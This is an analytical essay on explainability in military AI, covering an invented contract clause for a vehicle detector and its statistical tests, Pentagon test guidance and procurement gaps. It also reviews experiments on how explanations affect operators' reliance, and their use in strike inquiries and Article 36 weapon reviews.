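Here is an invented clause for the vehicle detector. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

1. When an analyst selects a box labelled "armoured", the software shall outline the parts of the picture that most raised the score. The outlines shall cover at most 10% of the frame and appear within ten seconds on the ministry's computer.
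2. To test an outline, the ministry shall cover the outlined parts with bare ground and record the fall in the score. It shall then do the same with 100 random sets of patches of equal area. The outline passes if it causes a larger fall than at least 90 of the random sets.
3. The ministry shall test 29 pictures on each of four surfaces: snow, mud, sand and grass. It shall draw them at random from flights that the supplier has not seen, one picture per flight. All must pass.
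4. When the ministry repeats the explanation of an unchanged picture, at least 80% of the outlined area shall stay the same.
5. The supplier shall scramble the network's weights while the ministry watches. The new outlines shall overlap the old ones no more than random outlines would.
6. The ministry may run the detector as often as these tests require, and shall repeat them for every new version.

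The figure of 29 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the outlines really fail on 10% of pictures. Each trial then passes with probability 0.9, and all 29 pass with probability

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If the failure rate were 10%, the probability of 29 passes in a row would be about 0.047. This is below 5%, so after 29 straight passes the tester can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 10%. Twenty-eight passes are not quite enough, because the probability is then 0.052. At the same confidence level, claiming a failure rate under 5% requires 59 pictures without a failure, and claiming a rate under 1% requires 299.

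This rule would often reject a good product. An outline that fails on only 2% of pictures would have a 44% chance of failing at least one of 29 trials. The ministry could instead use 46 pictures per surface and allow one failure, which would support the same claim and pass the good product 77% of the time.

Retesting can also easily undermine the rule. A product with a true failure rate of 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing by luck, but if the supplier can submit ten such versions, each tested on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each one. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. The clause allows only one picture per flight because 29 frames of the same lorry would be closer to one trial than to 29.

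Random sampling also measures only typical performance, whereas an enemy would search for the worst cases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that machine-learning systems may need separate tests for average and worst cases, because an ordinary test plan can miss failures that lie between its test points. It suggests searching for these failures by using each result to choose the next test.

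### Putting the flawed detector through the clause

Suppose the supplier uses D-RISE. At about 70 seconds per picture on the hardware described earlier, the 116 pictures would take a little over two hours, which a test laboratory could easily manage. But 70 seconds exceeds the ten-second limit in the first part. The supplier could cut the masks from 5,000 to about 700, which would make the outlines noisier and might fail the repeat test, or it could switch to a faster but less faithful method. The ministry should ask whether the analyst needs the outline in ten seconds, because the limit may reduce fidelity more than intended.

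The second part has a worse fault, because a faithful explanation can fail it. If the detector needs only some snow, hiding one patch barely changes the score, as with D-RISE's masks. Hiding correctly outlined snow would then lower the score no more than hiding random patches. An insertion test helps. If the tester shows the detector only the outlined snow against bare ground, the score rises to 0.50 and the "armoured" label returns. Random patches of snow would do the same, so the tester could conclude that the label doesn't depend on any part of the vehicle.

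The most serious gap is that a detector could pass every part of the clause and still classify farm lorries as armoured vehicles. The clause tests only whether the outlines correctly show what the detector relied on. If the detector relied on snow, an outline around the snow would pass even though the decision was bad. The ministry needs a separate requirement for the detector itself.

The Pentagon's guidebook describes a suitable technique, *metamorphic testing*, for cases where testers don't know the right output but know how it should respond to a change in the input. For example, changing the ground under a vehicle shouldn't alter its label. With the invented scores, moving the tank from snow to bare ground lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.60, but the label stays "armoured". Moving the lorry lowers its score from 0.50 to 0.10 and changes its label, a fault that a tester who tried only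 tanks would have missed.

This test takes less work than meeting the whole explanation clause and gives a more conclusive result, but someone has to think of running it. The explanation clause is therefore most useful to testers who investigate what the outlines show.

### What the Pentagon's test guidance requires

Pentagon instructions and manuals specify what testers must do, and guidebooks describe how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The two kinds of document have different gaps in their coverage of explainability.

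The binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, where representative users try a system in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) distinguishes this from developmental testing, which checks that a system meets the contract. The DoD manual defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions, and makes it part of the evidence on whether a system is effective and suitable. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is meant to work.

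The manual specifies no threshold or measurement method for any of this. Two test agencies could evaluate the same detector's interpretability, one with a questionnaire and the other with a prediction task, and reach opposite conclusions. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures mature, so it doesn't yet cover commercial language models.

It sets much firmer requirements for access and data. Programme managers must ensure that testers have the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers are to help shape contracts so that they also receive the network's design and trained weights. The final test pictures must not overlap with the training pictures, must include unfamiliar conditions, and must stay hidden from the developers. Testing the vehicle detector this way would probably reveal the snow problem before anyone drew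 a saliency map.

In the Department of Defense guidebook, explanation methods provide evidence that a model decides for the right reasons. Testers need this evidence because they can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a model may do well on those by "getting lucky". The guidebook recommends feature attribution, LIME, metamorphic testing and monitoring during use. It also recommends keeping diagnostic equipment in the fielded system, despite the added weight, power use and cooling, because every retraining changes the model's performance.

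The guidebook's chapter on these methods includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful, and no pass mark. A tester could follow it and produce a map without checking that the map is faithful. The chapter also describes calculating Shapley values by retraining the model without each input, whereas SHAP software usually hides inputs from a model that is already trained. A supplier and a tester could therefore both report "Shapley values" for the same detector but have calculated them differently.

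The Department of Defense (2025) issued a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September, but the services still have no common thresholds. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, finds that each service's test authority decides for itself what evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would not even have to read the Air Force's results. One service might therefore disregard a fidelity test that satisfied another.

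Passing an agreed test in the laboratory would not guarantee that an explanation is useful in the field. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, an outline can pass the deletion test and still not help the analyst.

### Where requirements get lost

Even a well-written explainability clause has no effect if it is left out of the contract. GAO's April 2026 review covered 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military, including Maven, which picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The review doesn't examine explainability, and its sample is too small to generalise from, but the problems it describes would undermine an explainability clause as easily as any other.

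Agencies sometimes acquire AI without clearly specifying what it must do. When one civilian agency bought maintenance software, the vendor added a chatbot without being asked. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliveries, and they are adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. GAO acknowledges that upgrades arrive sooner when vendors lead.

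Goussac and Boulanin say closer contact with suppliers can help by making a ministry explain why it needs AI at all. The risk is that suppliers end up writing the requirements. A supplier whose product draws saliency maps would naturally propose "shall display a saliency map", which its product already meets. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. A unit at war will not draft a fidelity test, so any fidelity requirement would have to be a condition for listing a product in the catalogue. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

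Haste can also prevent an agency from setting requirements. The US emergency management agency, FEMA, used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the software after the award.

Requirements also fail on data rights. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out which rights they needed, and still wanted more training afterwards. FEMA couldn't share the output of a damage-assessment model with state governments because it hadn't secured the rights at the start. A ministry without such rights might be unable to pass a saliency map to an investigator or an ally.

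Rights over the model matter as much for explanation. The scrambling test requires the model's weights, or at least a supplier willing to run it under supervision. D-RISE works without the weights but requires many runs of the detector. For 116 pictures with 5,000 masks each, it takes 580,000 runs. Many agencies now buy AI as a service, and a vendor could make the test unaffordable by charging for each run, or impractical by limiting the number of runs, without refusing it outright. The vendor could also update the model during the test. The example clause therefore covers the right to run the detector and the testing of new versions.

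Suppliers will want payment for access. The Pentagon's guidebook suggests inviting bids at several levels of openness, so that the buyer can compare the price of the information with the cost of the testing it would save. This seems sensible, because without those prices a ministry can't tell whether a less open system would be cheaper overall.

Agencies also often lose what they learn as buyers. FEMA staff noticed that their damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training pictures. This is the same kind of fault as the detector's problem with snow. Staff told the vendor but didn't document the problems, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another year, although it has since retired the system. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. In 2022 the Pentagon promised standard AI contract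 language as part of a toolkit for buyers, which was still in development in September 2025.

Britain has built part of the independent testing capacity that Goussac and Boulanin call for. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Explainability is not on that list, perhaps because there is no agreed benchmark for it.

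Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test methods. Their evidence comes from policy papers, interviews and a closed workshop, so it shows where a requirement could enter the process better than it shows how often one does. Publishing fidelity tests would work well as long as the test pictures stay secret. A supplier that knew about the deletion test in advance could choose an explanation method that passes it, which is what the ministry wants.

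## Whether explanations help operators rely on the right outputs

Only experiments with people can show whether a faithful explanation helps an operator. Operators with calibrated trust accept correct labels and reject incorrect ones. If an explanation makes operators accept more correct labels but also more incorrect ones, it has raised their trust without improving its calibration.

### An invented example: 100 alerts

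Suppose the vehicle detector reports armour 100 times and is right 80 times. The operator decides correctly by accepting a right report or rejecting a wrong one. The supplier then adds explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76.8 (96%) |
| Wrong alerts accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 81.8 |

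With explanations, the operator accepts about ten more alerts in every hundred and would probably report more trust in the detector, but accuracy is slightly lower. The operator is also worse at telling right alerts from wrong ones, because the gap between their acceptance rates has fallen from 40 percentage points to 21.

The totals also don't show that the kind of mistake has changed. The operator now dismisses about three armoured vehicles instead of eight, but accepts 15 false alarms instead of ten. If an accepted alert can lead to a strike, and a dismissed vehicle will probably appear again in later video, this change is for the worse.

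The effect on accuracy depends heavily on how reliable the detector is. If 95 of the 100 alerts were right and the operator's habits stayed the same, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 88 to about 92. If only 60 were right, explanations would lower it from 74 to about 68. An experiment with a very reliable AI could therefore find that explanations improve accuracy, even though they make people worse at telling right alerts from wrong ones.

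Accepting a wrong alert isn't always careless, even though it looks like automation bias. An operator who sees only the image the detector processed, and knows that 80% of its alerts are right, would decide correctly 80% of the time by accepting them all. To do much better, the operator needs information that separates the wrong alerts from the right ones, which an explanation may or may not provide.

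### Stated trust and actual reliance

To measure reliance, researchers have to record decisions, because a questionnaire can measure only how much people say they trust a system. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyber intrusions on drones, records each operator's answer before and after the AI's advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. A fall in the second rate suggests over-reliance that a trust questionnaire could miss.

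*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the pattern in the invented example. People relied more on an AI's predictions when these came with explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy barely changed. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

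People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. After seeing the explanations, they still didn't accept every answer, and they got no better at picking out the ones they should accept. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants.

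### The Army's transparency model

The US Army Research Laboratory has studied the problem for longer, mostly with software agents that recommend plans to a person supervising several vehicles. Its researchers use the *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* model, or SAT. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The model sets out three levels of information that an agent can display to support this:

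- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and planning.
- Level 2 covers its reasons.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is.

Only Level 2 explains why the system gave an output. Level 3 is closer to predictability. If an experiment adds several levels at once and performance improves, the Level 2 information may not be the cause.

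Much of the evidence for the model has this limitation. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises experiments from two projects, reports that people consistently performed better, and found agents more trustworthy, as the agents became more transparent. In one experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for missions with several unmanned vehicles. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response times did not.

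The agent in that experiment made its mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. A person who had this information could check the agent's plan against it. The operator of the vehicle detector may have only the picture the detector used to check its label against.

### Reasons that people could check

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest test of reasons alone. The study recruited 60 people, with an average age of 21, through a Florida university. Each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles over three missions. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and six wrong. Participants also had to answer messages from headquarters and look for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds.

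One group of 20 saw only the suggestions. Another also saw the reason for each one, such as fog on the road ahead. A third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. All three groups received reports from headquarters, which sometimes showed that a hazard had cleared.

| What the group saw | Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Trust score, from 12 to 84 |
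|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 0.85 | 3.25 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.10 | 1.14 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 0.75 | 2.65 | 61.6 |

When suggestions came with reasons, people accepted 19% of the wrong ones, compared with 54% without them (p = 0.001), and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. This is how calibrated trust should look, and the reverse of the invented example. Total scores rose by less, from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18 (p = 0.053, just short of significance), partly because most suggestions were right and people in every group usually accepted those.

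The extra detail removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age of the information was ambiguous because participants had no rule for deciding whether a four-hour-old report was still good, and that this ambiguity encouraged them to go along with the agent. A supplier who added "61% of this score comes from the background" to a saliency map might cause the same problem unless someone taught operators what to do with the number.

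The group that relied on the agent most appropriately also reported the least trust in it. Its trust score was significantly lower than that of the group shown the age of the information, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons. A ministry that used a trust questionnaire to choose between these displays would probably have picked one of the two that led to worse reliance.

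In a follow-up experiment, participants were also told about hazards on the alternative route. Giving reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, and individual differences mattered more. Reasons may therefore help most when operators know little about the situation but have at least one independent fact to check the reasons against.

These reasons were simpler than explanations of a neural network's output. The experimenters had fixed the agent's suggestions and messages in advance, so fidelity was not a concern. A saliency map may be unfaithful to the network, and the operator has to interpret it before comparing it with other information.

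### Army pilots

Only one of these experiments used serving military personnel. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. When the software estimated that a pilot had too much to do, it could take over one of the jobs.

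Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and in the other two the panel was hidden. In half of the sessions the software only suggested taking over a job, and in the other half it took over the job automatically.

The panel had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.098), but giving pilots a choice about handing over a job did (p = 0.002). The trust measure combined questionnaires with how much the pilots used the automation and how long they watched jobs it was handling. The difference came mainly from watching time. When they had a choice, pilots spent less time checking the fuel tanks the software was managing, but their questionnaire answers hardly changed.

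Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. However, they had set the software to perform most jobs at about 80%, so a pilot who stopped watching may have been complacent. Pilots with a choice also scored higher on understanding the situation, but one question was which jobs the software had recently handled, and someone who switched the automation on can answer that more easily.

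They also conclude that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring, and they recommend hiding such information by default. These conclusions seem to conflict with their figures. Pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. Once the reversed scoring is undone, average multitasking scores were 0.76 and 0.83 in the two sessions with the panel, against 0.62 and 0.64 without it. Monitoring scores were also slightly higher with the panel, as were scores for predicting what would happen next. Unless the table of averages is mislabelled, the panel helped on these measures.

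The study is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to show explanations to military operators. Its panel also explained why the software would take over a job, which is different from explaining why a detector labelled a lorry as armoured. No experiment covered here measured how many wrong labels officers or intelligence analysts accepted when shown a classifier's explanations.

### Time pressure and workload

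Operators in combat may have seconds to decide, and few experiments reproduce this time pressure. RoboLeader's users were busy and had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so the decision itself was not rushed.

Under those conditions, Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between the groups, in either participants' ratings or eye measurements. Participants who saw both the reason and the age of the information reported less time pressure than those who saw only the reason, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

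Tighter time limits may change the result. In Oregon State's experiment for DARPA, people given both kinds of explanation ran out of time most often. An explanation's length and style may matter too. In the study of persuasive explanations, the most persuasive version made people much slower without making them more accurate.

Whether an explanation is practical therefore depends on the job. An analyst who reviews recorded video before a planned strike may have several minutes to look at an outline. The crew of a close-in gun defending a ship against a missile does not have that long, and D-RISE could not draw the map in time.

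### Wood's argument for prediction and teamwork

Wood, a philosopher, argues that explanations are mainly for the engineers who design and repair a system, and that operators need to be able to predict what it will do. If a weapon operates without supervision, people can read an explanation only beforehand. An explanation that covered every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might meet a target would be too long to use, but a shorter one might leave out the condition that matters.

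Wood sees a similar dilemma where a person does supervise the system. A brief explanation may leave out whatever the AI is getting wrong, while a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training to understand. People who have watched a system perform well may also start to treat its explanations as justifications and stop looking for flaws in them.

Military commanders might assume that someone trained on one explainable system can safely operate another, because the explanations will make up for the missing training. Explainability could also become a "check box" that gets a system approved even though nobody can predict what it will do.

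Wood illustrates the alternative with a pet dog, Buddy, whose sniffing takes six recognisable forms. The owner can tell when Buddy has smelled food and needs to go on the lead. Describing this sniffing as "a bit faster and more frantic" is little help to a stranger who doesn't know what normal sniffing looks like. An animal psychologist might explain a dog's behaviour better than its handler but predict it less well.

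In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the aircraft for a fighter. Wood attributes the shootdown to failures of teamwork between the crew and their systems, including overconfidence and a poor interface, rather than to opaque software. But a display that shows the evidence for a system's label is also part of the interface, so the case doesn't clearly count against explanations.

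### Operators as handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a later article by Wood, builds on the comparison with dogs by proposing that the operator of an opaque system become its *handler* and start working with it while engineers are still training it. Handlers would see the training data and the system's early mistakes, and would try to trick or break it. They would then take it into the field, decide when conditions were too risky to use it, help technicians diagnose its faults and have a say in retraining.

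This could work very well for the vehicle detector. A handler who had looked through the training photographs might notice how much snow was in them, and one trying to break the detector might well park a lorry in a snowy field. The handler would then know, before deployment, about a fault that ordinary accuracy tests had missed.

The article recognises that a dog's mistake usually affects one place, while networked software can repeat the same mistake across many vehicles. Handlers may also grow too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One bomb disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. As a remedy, the article suggests pairing the handler with the program, which can move to another vehicle when one is destroyed.

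The proposal is harder to apply to commercial AI, which usually arrives already trained. A supplier that keeps its photographs secret is unlikely to let soldiers watch the training. Frequent updates can also make a handler's knowledge outdated, because a new version may behave differently. And the proposal needs many skilled people, ideally one handler for each system or small group of systems, whereas armed forces often want AI so that one person can supervise more machines.

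### How both ideas fare against the experiments

Some findings support Wood. In DARPA's programme, explanations helped engineers find the fault in the Amidar agent but did not reliably help Oregon State's participants predict their agent's behaviour. RoboLeader's users did worse when they received more detail, which is consistent with the warning about long explanations.

But the RoboLeader experiment is evidence that explanations can help operators. Its participants were not engineers and had about an hour and a half of training, yet they accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a short reason. Being better at predicting the agent in general might not have been enough, because they needed to know what a particular suggestion relied on before they could compare it with the latest report.

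*AI, Trust, and Teaming* also suggests that people may trust a system more if it offers no explanations, because the lack of explanations is an honest sign that they must judge for themselves. RoboLeader's users reported slightly more trust when it gave no reasons than when it did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But users who got no reasons did not judge for themselves more often, and they accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions.

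None of these studies compared handlers who had helped train a system with operators who received it already trained, so the benefit of a handler's intuition is plausible but untested. Charles River's participants formed false ideas about their AI helper, which gives some reason for caution.

The article accepts part of this. It says an explanation might help a handler who already knows the system well, or might create a false sense of security that dulls the handler's instincts, and that only research on real teams can show which.

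The best argument for showing operators explanations during use is that they can add information about a particular decision to what the operator already knows about the system. An operator may know that a tank detector is unreliable on snow, but a snowy picture can still contain a tank. Suppose the explanation accurately outlines the part of the picture the detector used. If the outline surrounds the barrel and tracks, the operator has some reason to accept the label. If it surrounds only the road, the operator should look again. This helps only if the operator has time to look and has learned to recognize a bad outline.

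Showing explanations selectively may also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them. It hypothesizes that supporting explanations will do more good if they appear only when a user's trust is low, because they will keep the user from dismissing good advice while adding less over-reliance than if they always appeared. This approach would need great care in a weapon, since the operator's low trust might be justified.

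### Alternatives to explanations

Several other aids could help an operator decide which labels to doubt:

| Aid | What it gives the operator | How it could fail on the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | An estimate of how likely the label is to be right | Scores that are accurate in winter may be wrong in spring |
| Warning outside the operational design domain | Notice that conditions differ from those the system was designed for | It may stay silent for a lorry on snow |
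| Training on known failures | A rule for when to check further | It doesn't cover faults that nobody has found |

An operator can read a confidence score at a glance. Ideally, about nine in ten labels scored 0.90 would be right, and the unit could then send low-scoring labels to a second analyst. In the invented scores, a lorry on snow gets 0.50 and a tank on bare ground gets 0.60, so a rule to check everything below 0.70 would catch the lorry but would also send the tank for checking. However, a neural network's raw score isn't automatically a reliable probability. Testers have to compare scores with results, and the comparison holds only for conditions like those in the test.

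A simple domain warning would miss this problem. The training photographs included both snow and civilian vehicles, so a lorry on a snowy road contains nothing new to the detector. Only the combination was rare. A useful warning would have to be based on how many civilian vehicles on snow the training set contained, much as Shaya's rule for radar compares viewing angles for each type of vehicle. The supplier would have to share that information or build the warning itself.

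Training operators on a fault that testers have found can be very effective. Suppose that 40 of the 100 alerts come from snowy ground, and 15 of those are wrong. An operator trained to check all 40 with a second camera judges 90% of them correctly, which gives 36 correct decisions. The operator accepts the other 60 without checking, and 55 of them are right. That makes 91 correct decisions, compared with 82 in the original example. Much of the gain comes from the second camera, and the 40 extra checks take time, but the training helps the operator limit those checks to the alerts most likely to be wrong.

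How instructors describe the failures can also affect how much operators rely on the detector. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes an experiment in which people relied on a decision aid more after they learned why it made mistakes. Greater reliance helps people who had been rejecting good advice, but a lesson about snow could also reassure operators that they understand the detector and lead them to accept its other errors. Instructors should therefore have operators practise on wrong labels and measure how many they reject.

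Detector crews could study explanations as part of that practice before a mission, like the players in Charles River's later war-game experiment. They would then have time to compare many pictures, and instructors could tell them which labels were wrong.

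## What explanations add to accountability and legal review

An investigator may have months to use an explanation, far longer than the seconds an operator may have. Marijan cites the US National Academies' distinction between *display transparency*, a real-time view of what a system is doing, and explainability, a retrospective account of the reasons for an output. Explainability has an obvious use in inquiries into wrongful strikes, though investigators can answer most of their questions from ordinary records.

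### An invented inquiry

Suppose the vehicle detector labels a farm lorry on a snowy road "armoured". An analyst accepts the label, a commander approves a strike, and the strike kills the driver. Investigators arrive a week later.

| Question | Where the answer is | What the investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | Update log | Version 2.1, installed nine days earlier |
| What picture did it receive? | Stored video frame | A lorry on snow, which scored 0.50 |
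| What did the screen display? | Screen recording | A red box and the word "armoured", with no score |
| What did the analyst know? | Training records, messages and interviews | A one-day course had not mentioned snow |
| Who approved its use? | Signed approvals and test reports | A commander, relying on tests with the same winter photographs |
| Why was the label "armoured"? | Experiments on the stored model | The snow raised the score |

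Reviewers need an explanation of the model's output only to answer the last question. To answer the others, they need records, which someone must have decided to keep long before the strike.

The investigators should first run the stored version on the stored frame. If the score is 0.50 again, the records are consistent. If it is 0.20, they may have the wrong version or an altered frame, and any explanation they produced would describe a different event.

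The score also raises the question of why someone set the threshold for armour at 0.50. A lower threshold catches more tanks but puts more civilians at risk. Wood cites Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. He infers that designers acting in good faith will accept more missed targets to reduce false alarms. If the project's files showed that someone had lowered the threshold from 0.70 to find more tanks, that could matter more than anything the investigators learned about the network.

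To find out why the detector chose the label, they replace the snow in the frame with bare ground, and the score falls to 0.10. This counterfactual explanation covers only one lorry, and the edited picture might have confused the network, so they collect real photographs of 20 other lorries, each with and without snow. The label changes for 17 of them. They then get the supplier's list of training photographs and discover the winter exercise. The list explains how the detector came to use snow, and the experiments connect that fault to this death.

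A saliency map might have led them to the snow sooner, but at a hearing it would be weaker evidence than an experiment that both sides can repeat, because it is easier to slant. Explanation methods often disagree, so the supplier's expert could pick one that highlighted a long pipe on the back of the lorry.

Marijan argues that some explainability is necessary afterwards to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person's decision led to a potential war crime. In this case, the records already show that the label was wrong and that the analyst accepted it. The explanation helps investigators establish whether the error was a fluke or a fault that someone could have found earlier, which affects who should answer for it. It also gives them a reason to re-examine every earlier strike on snowy ground and to warn other units.

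### The Minab school strike

No public inquiry into a wrongful strike appears to have depended on an explanation of a model's output. The nearest case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that an initial US military investigation found that US forces were probably responsible. Their sources said the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.

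AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Maven Smart System helped to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and choose weapons for them. But unnamed sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame people for the strike. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

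The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, describes two central failures. People missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, and computer systems were not connected to each other. The article also says that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear from these accounts whether any software proposed the compound or moved it up the list.

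If the reported causes are right, the most useful evidence is the date of the pictures, a record of where the analyst's note went and a log of what the reviewers opened. An explanation could have been faithful and still useless. For example, "This site is listed as a Revolutionary Guard compound" would have correctly described the software's data, which left out the school. An article in Lawfare also considers bad data the likely cause. It holds the Pentagon responsible and says the Pentagon already has the tools to use AI responsibly. Investigators would still need the software's logs, because a high priority score might have led people to check the target less carefully.

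### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined, although the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules. Some lawyers argue that every state has a similar duty in practice, because a state can't avoid using unlawful weapons unless it checks them.

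Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The duty still applies when a state buys a finished commercial product, because the article covers acquisition. A munition guided by the vehicle detector would clearly need a review. It is less clear whether the same software needs one if it only labels video for analysts, because lawyers disagree about which decision support systems count as a means or method of warfare.

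For the munition, the reviewer's main concern is whether soldiers can direct it at military targets in the conditions where they expect to use it. Performance tests are the most direct evidence, provided that the testers break down the results. Suppose they try the detector on 1,000 pictures of civilian vehicles:

| Ground | Pictures | Labelled "armoured" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 900 | 9 | 1% |
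| Snow | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

A reviewer who saw only the bottom row might approve the munition for use all year. If a saliency map highlighted the snow, the reviewer would have reason to ask for the other two rows and could then forbid the munition's use on snow. Such a condition fits the wording of Article 36, under which a weapon may be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others.

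Once the reviewer has test results for snow, an explanation adds little about snow, but it can still help with untested conditions. If experiments show that any white surface raises the score, the reviewer can ask about salt flats and pale sand. The explanation may be wrong, so the reviewer should request tests on those surfaces instead of relying on it.

Article 36 does not mention explanations. *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021) examines whether armed forces can adopt opaque models because they perform better and still meet their obligations under the laws of war. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A reviewer could take the narrower view that opacity makes a weapon unlawful only if it prevents people from foreseeing and limiting its effects. On that view, a detector that performs well on every surface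 where the army will use it might pass review without any explanation.

That approach depends on thorough testing. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that developers have often sidelined testing to build systems quickly, and that speed and scale now take priority over legal compliance. A reviewer might then have neither good test results nor a reliable explanation. Retraining also causes a problem, because the old review describes a model the army no longer uses. A sensible rule would be to reopen the legal review whenever a new version's test results differ much from the previous version's.

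### Whether opacity leaves nobody responsible

Philosophers and lawyers have argued since at least 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People are usually to blame for harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. In the invented strike, the engineers never wrote a rule about snow. The commander didn't know that the detector had learned one, and the analyst saw only a label. The detector itself can't deserve blame or punishment, so on this argument nobody is responsible for the man's wrongful death.

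*AI, Trust, and Teaming* replies that the people who deploy an opaque system are responsible for it as a handler is responsible for a dog. The machine only executes processes, so humans still decide whether and where to use it. The article adds that if people can't predict a system well enough to control its effects, they must not use it. A commander could not plead ignorance after deploying a system without understanding it well enough, because that deployment was itself the wrong.

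This reply is convincing when a commander sends the detector somewhere nobody has tested it, but less so when the commander read the test report, kept to the stated conditions and asked about known faults, while the supplier kept its photographs secret. Blaming that commander for an error caused by snow would be unfair. Other candidates for blame include the supplier who knew that most pictures of armour came from one exercise, the testers who reused those pictures, and the officials who signed a contract without rights to the data. Many people may each have made a small mistake, so that no single share looks serious enough to punish.

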